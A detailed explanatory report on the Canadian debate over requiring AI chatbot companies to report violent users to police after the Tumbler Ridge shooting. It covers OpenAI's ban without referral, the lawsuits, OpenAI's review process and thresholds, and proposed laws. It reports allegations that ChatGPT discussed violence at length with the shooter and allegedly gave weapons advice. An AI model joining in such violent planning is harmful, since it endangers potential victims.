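# Privacy and surveillance objections to mandatory police reporting by AI chatbots after Tumbler Ridge

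## What happened at Tumbler Ridge, and what did OpenAI know beforehand?

A proposed law on mandatory police reporting by AI chatbots would require companies such as OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, to tell police when a user's conversations suggest that the user may seriously hurt someone. Canadian politicians took up the idea in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a British Columbia town of about 2,700 people. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police. Supporters of a reporting rule see those conversations as a warning that should have been passed on. Privacy advocates and several academics object that such a rule would make companies monitor private conversations on behalf of the state.

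The main events are not in doubt, but it is much less clear what the shooter typed and who inside OpenAI decided against calling the police. OpenAI has not published the conversations, and public accounts of both points come from press reports citing unnamed sources and from claims that no court has tested.

### The account that OpenAI closed in June 2025

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. In June 2025 an automated system flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who would carry out the shooting at the age of 18. Flagging means marking a conversation or account for human review, usually with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Reviewers at OpenAI then had to judge whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether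 the case warranted a referral, which is a company's own decision to pass a user's conversation or identity to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its rules but made no referral because, O'Leary wrote, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning."

Those words describe OpenAI's threshold, the level of risk or evidence at which it would refer a conversation. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes the company's usual wording as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and to be able to act on it, and imminent if the act would happen soon. A reviewer who takes "imminent" literally would not report a user who is serious about violence that is still months away. Since the shooting came eight months after the ban, the reviewers may have correctly applied the test as it was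 then written and still failed to identify the future killer.

Accounts differ on how alarming the messages were. The American magazine Mother Jones (2026) described extensive activity involving scenarios of gun violence. The Government of British Columbia (2026) refers to "explicit, flagged threats". Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that lawyers for an injured child allege OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". A scenario, a threat and a plan call for different police responses, and only the conversations could show which description is accurate.

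The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the Canadian police. According to a summary of that report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, some of them saw the messages as a sign of real-world violence and urged company leaders to contact the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* gives the same account. Fortune (2026), also relying on the Journal, wrote instead that the staff decided not to call. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered telling the police and chose not to. O'Leary's letter does not mention a disagreement. The company defended its high bar for alerting police by arguing that broader alerts could cause unintended harm, and told BetaKit that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families.

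### The shooting and the meeting in Ottawa

On 10 February 2026, according to the authorities, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five children and an educational assistant before killing herself. The provincial government counts 27 wounded, while Bellisle (2026), in *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say*, reported 25.

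After OpenAI learned of the attack, it contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force that also polices many towns in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter, Van Rootselaar, in June 2025 without warning anyone outside the company. Once the shooter's name became public, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI found that Van Rootselaar had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed. It reported that account to the police as well.

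The public learned of the earlier ban later in February, from the Wall Street Journal. Solomon summoned senior OpenAI leaders to Ottawa, where he and the ministers of justice, public safety, and identity and culture met them on 24 February. BetaKit reported that they discussed how OpenAI recognizes an "imminent and credible risk" and how a case moves from software to human reviewers. They did not discuss the details of the Tumbler Ridge case, because the RCMP investigation was still open. Solomon left disappointed, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would make changes if OpenAI did not. Two days later O'Leary sent her letter, in which she listed pledges and said that OpenAI would refer the banned account under its newer criteria if it found the account today.

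The privacy debate began over a possible reporting duty, which would legally require companies to notify police when a set condition is met. In June 2025 OpenAI was applying its own policy and could choose its own threshold for notifying police. Under a reporting duty, Parliament or a regulator would help set that threshold, and a company that failed to report could be breaking the law.

A duty to report might apply only to dangers that a company has already noticed, or it might also require proactive monitoring, which means searching all users' content for signs of danger without a prior complaint or suspicion. OpenAI was already doing something close to this by choice, since software first flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations, according to O'Leary. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and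 report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with a chatbot.

### The apology and the lawsuits

On 9 March the parents of a critically wounded girl filed a civil suit alleging that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In April the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. Their claims included wrongful death, negligence and product liability, according to WFTV, a Florida television station. They accused OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting.

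Altman apologized that same month, in a letter to the people of Tumbler Ridge, for not alerting the police when OpenAI first flagged the account. According to Fortune, he wrote that an apology was needed to recognize "the harm and irreversible loss your community has suffered". Nobody disputes that OpenAI failed to call the police, but whether the law required a call and whether one would have saved anyone are separate questions. OpenAI is fighting the lawsuits.

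Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded in June 2025 that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, then overruled the investigators. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove from direct knowledge.

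Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision, and denied that political or public relations concerns played a role. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, not to Lehane. The remarks Bond quoted do not make clear whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On 21 September the province filed its own suit in San Francisco. Its lawyers likewise say that the review team recommended a referral and that company leaders refused. For the claim that leaders overruled their staff, the province cites the whistleblowers who had spoken to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's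 *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. The suit therefore does not independently confirm the newspaper's story on this point.

Attorney General Niki Sharma told reporters that the province had asked for the shooter's conversations and that OpenAI had refused to hand them over. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, noted that no court had tested any of the province's allegations. The week before, OpenAI had asked the California court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims. It argued that the case belongs in British Columbia because many of the witnesses and records are there, and because the case involves the province's police, mental health care, firearms regulation and schools. Although this argument is about where to hold a trial, it also suggests that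 OpenAI may try to place some of the responsibility on the province.

### What emerged in the autumn

In the same week that the province sued, Mother Jones published what it described as conversations between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT, in which the chatbot discusses violence vividly and at length. If they are genuine, OpenAI would have to answer for what its product wrote as well as for its silence, which had been the main complaint until then. But *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) pointed out that the magazine did not disclose its sources. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), the federal government said that the magazine's article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, while the journalist behind it was still seeking answers from the company.

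*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes another media report, from November, alleging that ChatGPT joined in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack. The dates of these exchanges matter to the argument about reporting. When OpenAI's reviewers made their decision, they could see anything Van Rootselaar had written before the ban. Anything later would have passed through the second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting. A duty to report what the company had noticed would not have covered those later messages.

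On 6 October, American prosecutors announced that they had charged James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington, with conspiracy to commit murder in a foreign country. Bryant had allegedly been in contact with Van Rootselaar over Discord, a messaging service, for at least six months before the shooting. Prosecutors say that he encouraged the attack, gave advice, sent money and agreed to livestream it. They also say that he tried at various points to talk Van Rootselaar out of it, but never contacted the police. The acting US attorney in Seattle called the charge "novel" for a case of this kind.

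Bryant allegedly began advising the shooter in August 2025, about two months after OpenAI closed the first account, according to ABC News' *Washington state man charged with helping Canadian mass shooter plan for attack* (2026). If the prosecutors are right, ChatGPT was not the only place where the plan was visible, because Bryant was hearing about the intended killings almost daily, in far plainer terms than OpenAI says it saw in June, and told no one who could have stopped them.

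### Would a report in 2025 have changed the outcome?

British Columbia's lawyers wrote in their court filing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." They stopped short of saying it would have, and the case for their claim is reasonable. Police would have had eight months to intervene. Court documents in the Bryant case allege that Van Rootselaar took guns from her family's home in preparation, so officers who visited with a specific warning about gun violence might have asked how the family stored its firearms. They might also have kept checking on her through the autumn, when, if the American complaint is accurate, she was talking openly to Bryant about killing people.

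Van Rootselaar, however, already had a history of mental health contacts with police, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported within weeks of the attack. According to the American court documents, she had also spent two periods in an institution, the second after setting fire to her room. People with the power to intervene had therefore dealt with her in person before the attack. The RCMP would have learned from an OpenAI report that someone its officers already knew had been writing to a chatbot about gun violence. Whether that would have made a difference depends on what police already had on file and what officers could lawfully have done about words that OpenAI did not consider a plan.

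Bryant's alleged role makes this even harder to guess. W. Mike Herrington, the head of the FBI's Seattle office, said nobody can know whether the shooter would have gone ahead without Bryant's loyalty and willingness to run the livestream. If the shooter's decision to attack became firm in conversations from August onward, police visiting in June might have been too early to find a settled intention. They might equally have reached her when she was easiest to dissuade.

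A coroner's inquest may get closer to an answer than the lawsuits, which concern OpenAI's conduct. British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered one within weeks of the shooting. It will examine AI's role, whether state systems failed, how the shooter got the weapons, and what mental health care is available in remote areas, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

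## How does a chatbot conversation reach the police now?

OpenAI handled Van Rootselaar's account under a procedure it wrote itself and can change at any time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post from 28 April, describes the current version. Software scans conversations, reviewers look at the ones it flags, and investigators take up a limited number of serious cases before anyone contacts the police. OpenAI has described the early stages in some detail but has said very little about the last one.

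### From the first flag to the referral

OpenAI uses automated tools to scan what users write and how they behave. These include classifiers, reasoning models (AI models that work through a problem in steps before answering), and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. Together these tools amount to the proactive monitoring that critics fear a law would impose on every company.

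When the software flags an exchange, a trained reviewer can read it, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's activity over time. OpenAI says it limits this access, keeps it inside secure systems and binds reviewers to confidentiality. The added context protects some users, since earlier messages may make it plain that a flagged murder scene belongs to a novel. It also means that a stranger can read a good deal of private conversation because of one flagged sentence.

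The reviewer may dismiss the case, find that the user broke the rules, or pass it on for closer examination. For a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account, may close the user's other accounts, and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI doesn't report most bans for violence to the police, and Van Rootselaar's case ended at this stage in June 2025.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced additional, milder measures that it planned to begin introducing within weeks. ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seemed fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone. If that happened several times, OpenAI might pause the account for a while, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

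Cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a more thorough investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against what OpenAI calls "structured criteria". Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. The April post does not identify the person or team that makes the final decision, which the parties to the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits dispute.

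The post also doesn't specify what the police receive, but a Brazilian case described in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) gives some idea. OpenAI gave the FBI information about a 36-year-old farmer, and the FBI forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities accused the man of using ChatGPT for two months to talk about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. They held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

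If the lawyer is right, investigators had to judge the defendant's messages without seeing ChatGPT's replies. A violent sentence can read quite differently if the chatbot had just suggested a story, and the replies would also show whether ChatGPT encouraged him. But this is one defense lawyer's complaint about one case, so it does not establish what OpenAI usually sends.

Police who want more information than OpenAI volunteers must request it. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) requires American authorities to provide a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before it discloses account information, and a warrant or equivalent before it discloses what a user wrote. Canadian users deal with OpenAI's American company, since the Irish one serves only the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The RCMP may therefore have to go through a legal assistance treaty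 between Canada and the United States, unless OpenAI accepts a Canadian order. OpenAI can waive these requirements when someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but the officer must explain why there is no time to obtain legal process.

In the same policy, OpenAI promises to tell users before it discloses their data in response to a government demand, unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional. It makes no such promise about referrals it makes on its own initiative, so a user may first learn of one when an officer comes to the door.

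### What OpenAI changed in its criteria

OpenAI began loosening its test for a referral before the shooting, according to the letter O'Leary sent 16 days after the attack. She wrote that OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine the criteria, and had been changing its referral rules over the same period. If so, OpenAI was revising the rules while Van Rootselaar was still planning, and evidently did not go back and apply the new ones to the account it had closed in June.

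The older criteria below come from O'Leary's letter and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post published two months after the ban. The current criteria come from the letter and the April 2026 post.

| | Older criteria | Current criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a referral | An "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others"; in the June 2025 case, "credible and imminent planning" | An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
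| If a case meets the test | OpenAI "may" refer it | OpenAI says it notifies the police |
| Target, means and timing | Reviewers apparently gave weight to whether the user discussed them | The user need not discuss them explicitly |
| Who assesses the case | A small team with training in OpenAI's usage policies | Trained reviewers, then a deeper investigation, with mental health and behavioral experts for difficult cases |
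| Self-harm by adults | No referral to police, for privacy reasons | Crisis lines and advice to seek help; the April post mentions police referrals only for harm to others |

OpenAI mainly dropped the expectation that a dangerous user will tell the chatbot whom they mean to attack, how and when. That expectation was always weak, because a person can use ChatGPT to rehearse violence or feed an interest in it without writing out a plan. OpenAI also changed "may refer" to "we notify", which sounds firmer but is still company policy that nobody outside OpenAI enforces.

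The revised criteria keep the word "imminent", so reviewers must still decide that violence is close, but they do not need any statement of when it will happen. They presumably rely on other signs, which the April post does not list. The only example is O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account, and outsiders cannot test that while the company withholds the conversations. The looser test will also catch more people who never meant any harm, and the published criteria give no way to estimate how many.

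OpenAI treats a user who threatens suicide differently from one who threatens a classmate. In August 2025 it said that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to police, citing "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Privacy advocates make a similar argument about all chatbot conversations, and OpenAI accepted it here even though a life might be at stake. The company's April post does not repeat the commitment. It says that ChatGPT points people in distress to local crisis services, professionals and loved ones and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help.

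Minors are an exception. In September 2025 OpenAI said it would try to reach the parents of a young user who showed signs of distress and, if it could not, would contact the authorities "in case of imminent harm", according to Dexerto's *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may also get a warning about acute distress, though they cannot read the conversations. Constantin reports that since July 2026 they have also received an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. These alerts let OpenAI notify someone other than the police, but only in families with linked accounts.

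A risk of self-harm can be hard to distinguish from a risk of harm to others. Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. A reviewer who reads about despair in one conversation and guns in another has to decide which policy applies, and that decision determines whether the police are notified.

### The promises to Canada

O'Leary's letter made the first set of pledges. OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, direct distressed users to help in their own region, and improve its detection of banned users who return. It would also periodically reassess how readily its software flags possible violence. Direct contact has practical value because the Brazilian farmer's case passed through an American agency and a national ministry.

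Altman then spoke to Solomon by video on 4 March. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that much of what Altman agreed to closely matched the letter, including a direct contact with the RCMP and local support for people in distress. The most important addition was a review of old cases. Solomon said that OpenAI would apply its newer criteria to conversations it had already flagged and report to the RCMP anything it should have referred. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that he wanted the company to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year.

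Such a review could show whether Van Rootselaar's case was a rare miss or one of many. The evidence for the promise is the minister's statement, quoted by the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM, that Altman confirmed it. When BetaKit asked OpenAI, a spokesperson talked about stronger referral criteria and attention to local context but did not specifically confirm the review. OpenAI's April post does not mention it. It is unclear whether OpenAI carried out the review, and whether the RCMP received any old cases from it.

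Accounts of the promise to involve Canadian experts also differ. *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) lists "access to the company's safety office for Canadian experts" among the commitments, and criticizes all of them as a substitute for regulation. Solomon's statement was more cautious. It said OpenAI would assess how to include Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts in identifying and reviewing high-risk cases that involve Canadian users, which OpenAI could do without ever including them.

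On 10 April, Solomon said that the federal government's Canadian AI Safety Institute could now see all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). This access is useful, but it does not include a Canadian psychologist in OpenAI's decisions about Canadian teenagers.

Altman also kept his promise to apologize to the town, as Turki (2026) reported on 25 April in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*. It is harder to judge whether the pledge on local support was kept. In its April post, OpenAI says that ChatGPT shows users local crisis resources, but it does not single out Canada, and the company had already begun adapting these resources for the United States and Europe by August 2025. The post does not mention the contact with the RCMP, and it is unclear whether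 that contact is in operation or what happened to the review.

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) says British Columbia's lawsuit reveals that OpenAI never delivered its promised reforms. That is too sweeping, because the safety institute did see the protocols, and a claim in a lawsuit is not a finding. OpenAI has not made the claim easy to check. It has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents related to the shooting, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

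### How many people does OpenAI report?

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October that it had made "over 200" referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That is a little more than two a day from a service that, according to O'Leary, has hundreds of millions of users. Rijo points out that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with any earlier quarter. The disclosure therefore gives no figure for Canada and does not show whether OpenAI reports more people than it did before Tumbler Ridge.

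OpenAI also said that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports about the Brazilian farmer and a cyberstalking case in Florida as evidence. But the Brazilian referral cannot be one of the 200. If the authorities released the man on 13 August after 54 days, they must have detained him around 20 June, before the quarter began. His case may still be a good example of a referral that protected a child, but it is not evidence of what the 200 led to.

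OpenAI publishes more about requests that the police initiate. The figures for the second half of 2025 come from its report on government requests, and those for 2026 come from its *Trust & transparency* page. "Non-content" requests seek account information other than conversations.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Received, January–June 2026 |
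|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

The total rose from 309 to 794 in half a year. Adding any of these numbers to the 200 referrals could count the same user twice, because police who receive a referral can follow it with a warrant. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025, so at least in that period it did not hand over data every time an officer called a case urgent.

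OpenAI sends reports of child sexual abuse material and child endangerment to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse, which reviews them and passes them to police. According to OpenAI's child safety reporting, a report may include information about the user as well as the illegal content. The company filed 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026. A chatbot company can therefore report on a very large scale, but these cases are often simpler to judge than violent ones, because an abusive image is illegal in itself, while someone who reads a violent conversation has to predict what the user will do.

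OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering July to December 2026, in early 2027. The report may include more figures on violence. OpenAI has promised anonymized examples and "relevant data", with a new edition every six months. According to Rijo, it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

### Other companies, and conversations that no company sees

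The process described above is OpenAI's. Other large providers write their own rules, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft may use different thresholds or give their reviewers different access. Meta's terms, as quoted on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, allow it to share information with law enforcement "if we believe it is reasonably necessary" to deal with fraud and other illegal activity. Such a clause permits a company to call the police but doesn't specify how serious a conversation must be before it would do so. A proper comparison of providers would have to start with that threshold.

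Some conversations never reach a reviewer because OpenAI's software misses them. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that when ChatGPT failed to block harmful content, it was usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. According to the April post, some risks become clear only across a long conversation or several separate ones, so a tool that judges one message at a time could miss them. O'Leary does not say in the letter whether the software ever flagged anything Van Rootselaar wrote in her second account.

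The largest gap is outside ChatGPT, in the open-weight models that OpenAI and other developers have released. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computer. The conversation then never reaches the developer's servers, so there is no account to close and no employee who could read it and call the police.

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a set of ready-made safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies text. A company that builds a public chatbot on an open-weight model could use the classifier to flag dangerous conversations, but it would still need its own reviewers and a rule about when to contact the police. Someone running a model at home can leave the classifier out. Someone carefully planning violence who knows that OpenAI refers users to the police has an obvious reason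 to do that, while people who are merely angry or curious are more likely to stay on ChatGPT, where OpenAI can read what they write.

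## Who wants a legal duty to report, and what could it require?

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national law, rather than each company's own policy, to set the threshold for calling the police. By late February 2026 he was asking for a standard under which "all AI companies must report" people who use their products to plan violence, with "clear consequences" for companies that don't, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby credits OpenAI for coming clean after mass killings in Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The following week he asked OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to join him in pressing Ottawa for a duty to report, according to Q107's *B.C. premier says OpenAI CEO is prepared to apologize to Tumbler Ridge*.

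Many people agree with Eby that companies should not decide alone whether to report a threat. They disagree about how serious a threat must be before a company has to report it, and some share the opponents' worries about privacy.

### The case for a duty

Eby's first reason is that AI companies cannot be trusted to set their own reporting rules, as Island Social Trends, a Canadian news site, reported after provincial representatives met with OpenAI. A company has a business reason not to call the police, since customers may leave a service known for informing on them. CIPPIC, an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, adds that companies that misjudge a case face no public accountability or enforceable consequences. The lawsuits against OpenAI may change that, but only after people have died.

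In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to federal ministers, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026) accepted that OpenAI had a fair reason for caution, because police who turn up unannounced can harm a young person. But they wrote that the decision to report "cannot be a company's unilateral call". They want a regulatory framework to openly set the conditions and thresholds for reporting.

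Eby's second reason is that a single rule would apply to everyone. At present each company has its own policy, so a user whom one company would report can switch to another that would not. With a published legal threshold, users would also know in advance what could get them reported to the police. The rule would protect companies against privacy complaints too, because they would be "just following the law", as Eby said in paNOW's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026).

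Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that Canadian and American privacy statutes allow companies to disclose personal information in an emergency but do not require it. She concludes that OpenAI broke no law in either country by not reporting. But the families' lawyers argue that California negligence law already required a warning.

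Supporters can also point to professionals and companies that are already required to report. Robert Diab's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* lists three Canadian examples: doctors who suspect child abuse, banks that notice suspicious transactions, and internet providers that find child sexual abuse material on their systems. Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, opposes a strict duty for AI companies because he thinks they know too little about a user to tell a real threat from fiction or venting. He points out that police in Tumbler Ridge had made several mental health calls to the shooter's home and had once seized firearms there, while OpenAI had only the chats.

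Yet these facts also make a good argument for reporting. OpenAI knew about the conversations and the police knew about the guns, but neither had the other's information. Officers who remembered the household might have seen more significance in a few disturbing messages than a reviewer in San Francisco could. The argument is strongest when a company's staff have already read the conversation, because a report then lets more people see it but does not require the company to read anything new.

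Federal ministers have sounded sympathetic to a legal duty to report but have not committed to one. Solomon said that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake", BetaKit reported. Fraser's interest seemed broader than one missed case. He told reporters that the government needed to know "what conversations are taking place that law enforcement is currently blind to", according to paNOW. This broader interest is what privacy advocates fear. The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, expressed frustration with how technology companies handle the information they hold, according to the Canadian business publication The Logic. In the same article, a Conservative critic replied that Canadians should not have to sacrifice civil liberties to be safe online.

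The ministers did not turn these warnings into a reporting rule. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June, does not require AI companies to report violent content to police (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). She said the culture minister, Marc Miller, had told her the government preferred guidelines.

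The victims' families are asking a court to find that a duty already exists. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), by a consultant who shares the attorney general's surname, compares the province's complaint with one filed in April by the family of the murdered educational assistant. The province's eight claims have the same headings as the family's first eight, beginning with negligent failure to warn law enforcement. No court has applied such a duty to an AI company. Another claim, "negligent undertaking", is that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. If a court accepts this, companies that promise to watch for violence could face more legal risk than companies that promise nothing, which is a reason to prefer a statute that binds them all.

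Among the academics, Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, comes closest to endorsing a duty. She thinks a reporting provision should be "on the table" and that police should investigate a real safety concern even when the danger is not imminent, but she warns that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". Owen and Hayes want Parliament to regulate chatbots and set the thresholds, but they argue that a law built around reporting would have companies disclose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily with Charter protections". They also see reporting as a last resort that is useful only once the danger is close. Geist (2026) rejects the idea that Canada needs more disclosure to the authorities.

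### The separate request to change the Criminal Code

Niki Sharma has made two requests of the federal government, which news reports can make easy to confuse. The first is for a clear national threshold for reporting credible threats of violence. In a statement on Bill C-34, the B.C. government (2026) said that the bill "does fall short" of this request. The statement refers to "platforms", which could include social media as well as chatbots. The wider scope matters because Bryant and the shooter allegedly discussed the attack on Discord, which a law limited to AI companies would not cover.

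Her second request is for Criminal Code amendments that would create "a clear line to accountability" for AI companies (The Canadian Press, 2026). She made the remark in September, days after Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. This request concerns when a company should be criminally liable for what its chatbot tells a user, which is a separate question from whether it must report that user. A company could report a user promptly and still be liable for what its chatbot said, and a company whose chatbot refused every violent request could still break a reporting law by not reporting the user who made them.

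Prime Minister Mark Carney said the government was looking at AI companies' responsibilities and liabilities independently of her proposal. Fraser's office replied that the criminal law is "technology-neutral" and already applies to technology companies. Diab agrees that the Criminal Code needs no change. None of these comments addresses when a company should call the police.

### What a law would have to settle

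For privacy, the most important choice is whether the duty covers only what a company already knows or also requires it to search users' conversations. American law on child sexual abuse material imposes the narrower duty. According to Van Dort, a provider must report such material once it has actual knowledge of it, but need not screen for it or monitor accounts. A similar chatbot law would have covered the conversations that OpenAI's reviewers read in June 2025, without requiring companies that do not scan users' messages to start doing so.

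It would also give those companies a reason never to start looking, since they would have to report only what they found. Parliament could close this gap by requiring every provider to search, but the law itself would then put all users under proactive monitoring, including the great majority who have never said anything alarming. A compromise might cover dangers that a company "should have known" about, though cautious lawyers would probably read that as requiring companies to scan everything.

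The supporters' aims conflict most over the threshold for reporting. Eby wants companies to report people who are "planning violence", but OpenAI said it did not alert police because it had seen no credible and imminent planning. A law in Eby's words could therefore have left OpenAI's reviewers with much the same judgment to make. In an interview carried by CKOM, Laidlaw predicted that a legal baseline was "not going to differ very much" from the policy OpenAI already had. Van Dort likewise concedes that a mandatory law may not resolve hard cases such as Tumbler Ridge. To be sure of catching the Tumbler Ridge account, Parliament would need to drop the requirement of imminence, as Laidlaw would like, and accept that police would receive reports about many more people whose intentions are unclear.

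A law must also specify what the company hands over. It could limit a first report to the user's identity, location and the alarming passage, and require police to get a warrant for the rest, which may include months of private conversation. But an isolated passage can mislead, much as the Brazilian farmer's lawyer complained. Sending the entire exchange around the passage would be fairer to someone writing a novel, but it would intrude more on every user who is reported. The American child protection statute leaves the contents of a report largely to the provider's discretion, although Van Dort describes the full communication as mandatory. Canadian drafters would do better to specify the contents.

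Reports need not go straight to the police. Van Dort proposes a tipline that would consult a body of experts, who would decide whether to involve officers. Diab notes a Canadian parallel in the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre, which receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions and decides which ones to pass on. Such an intermediary could spare many harmless people a visit from an armed officer. But Van Dort would have companies send in the content that their algorithms flag as a serious threat, apparently without having an employee check it first. OpenAI's reviewers now dismiss some flagged conversations before anyone outside the company sees them. Under her plan, a semi-public agency would receive those conversations too, and would hold a large file on people who had done nothing wrong. Diab objects that the experts would still be working from fragments of language,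 supplied by software that scans millions of private conversations.

Penalties and immunity usually both encourage companies to report more. If a company is fined for staying silent but faces no penalty for a mistaken report, its safest policy is to report whenever it is in doubt. Diab expects this result. Eby's version includes both consequences for silence and protection from privacy complaints. Parliament could soften the effect by penalizing poor procedures rather than each wrong guess, or by withholding immunity from companies that report carelessly. Some immunity seems unavoidable, because a company that faces lawsuits whether or not it reports will resist any duty.

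The last choice, which politicians have discussed least, is whether to tell the user about the report. An immediate notice could warn someone who is about to commit a murder. But a user who never learns of a report cannot correct it, and may not know why a police database contains an entry about them. A notice sent after police have closed the matter or a judge's secrecy order has expired would leave time for the investigation and still give a wrongly reported user a chance to correct the report.

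### Duties that already exist

Several existing rules answer some of these questions. The table compares the main ones, along with the Canadian plan that the government dropped.

| Rule | Trigger | Duty to search? | Who receives the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's child sexual abuse material law (2011) | Reasonable grounds to believe that someone used the service for an offence | No | Police |
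| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | No | Police or judicial authorities |
| *Tarasoff* (California, 1976) | A therapist concludes, or should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone | No, but the therapist must assess the patient competently | The intended victim, the police or others who can help |
| *Smith v. Jones* (Canada, 1999) | A clear, serious and imminent danger to a person or group | No; the ruling permits disclosure and does not require it | Left to the circumstances |
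| Canada's 2021 online harms proposal | Harmful content; under one option, a suspected imminent risk of serious harm | Yes | Police |

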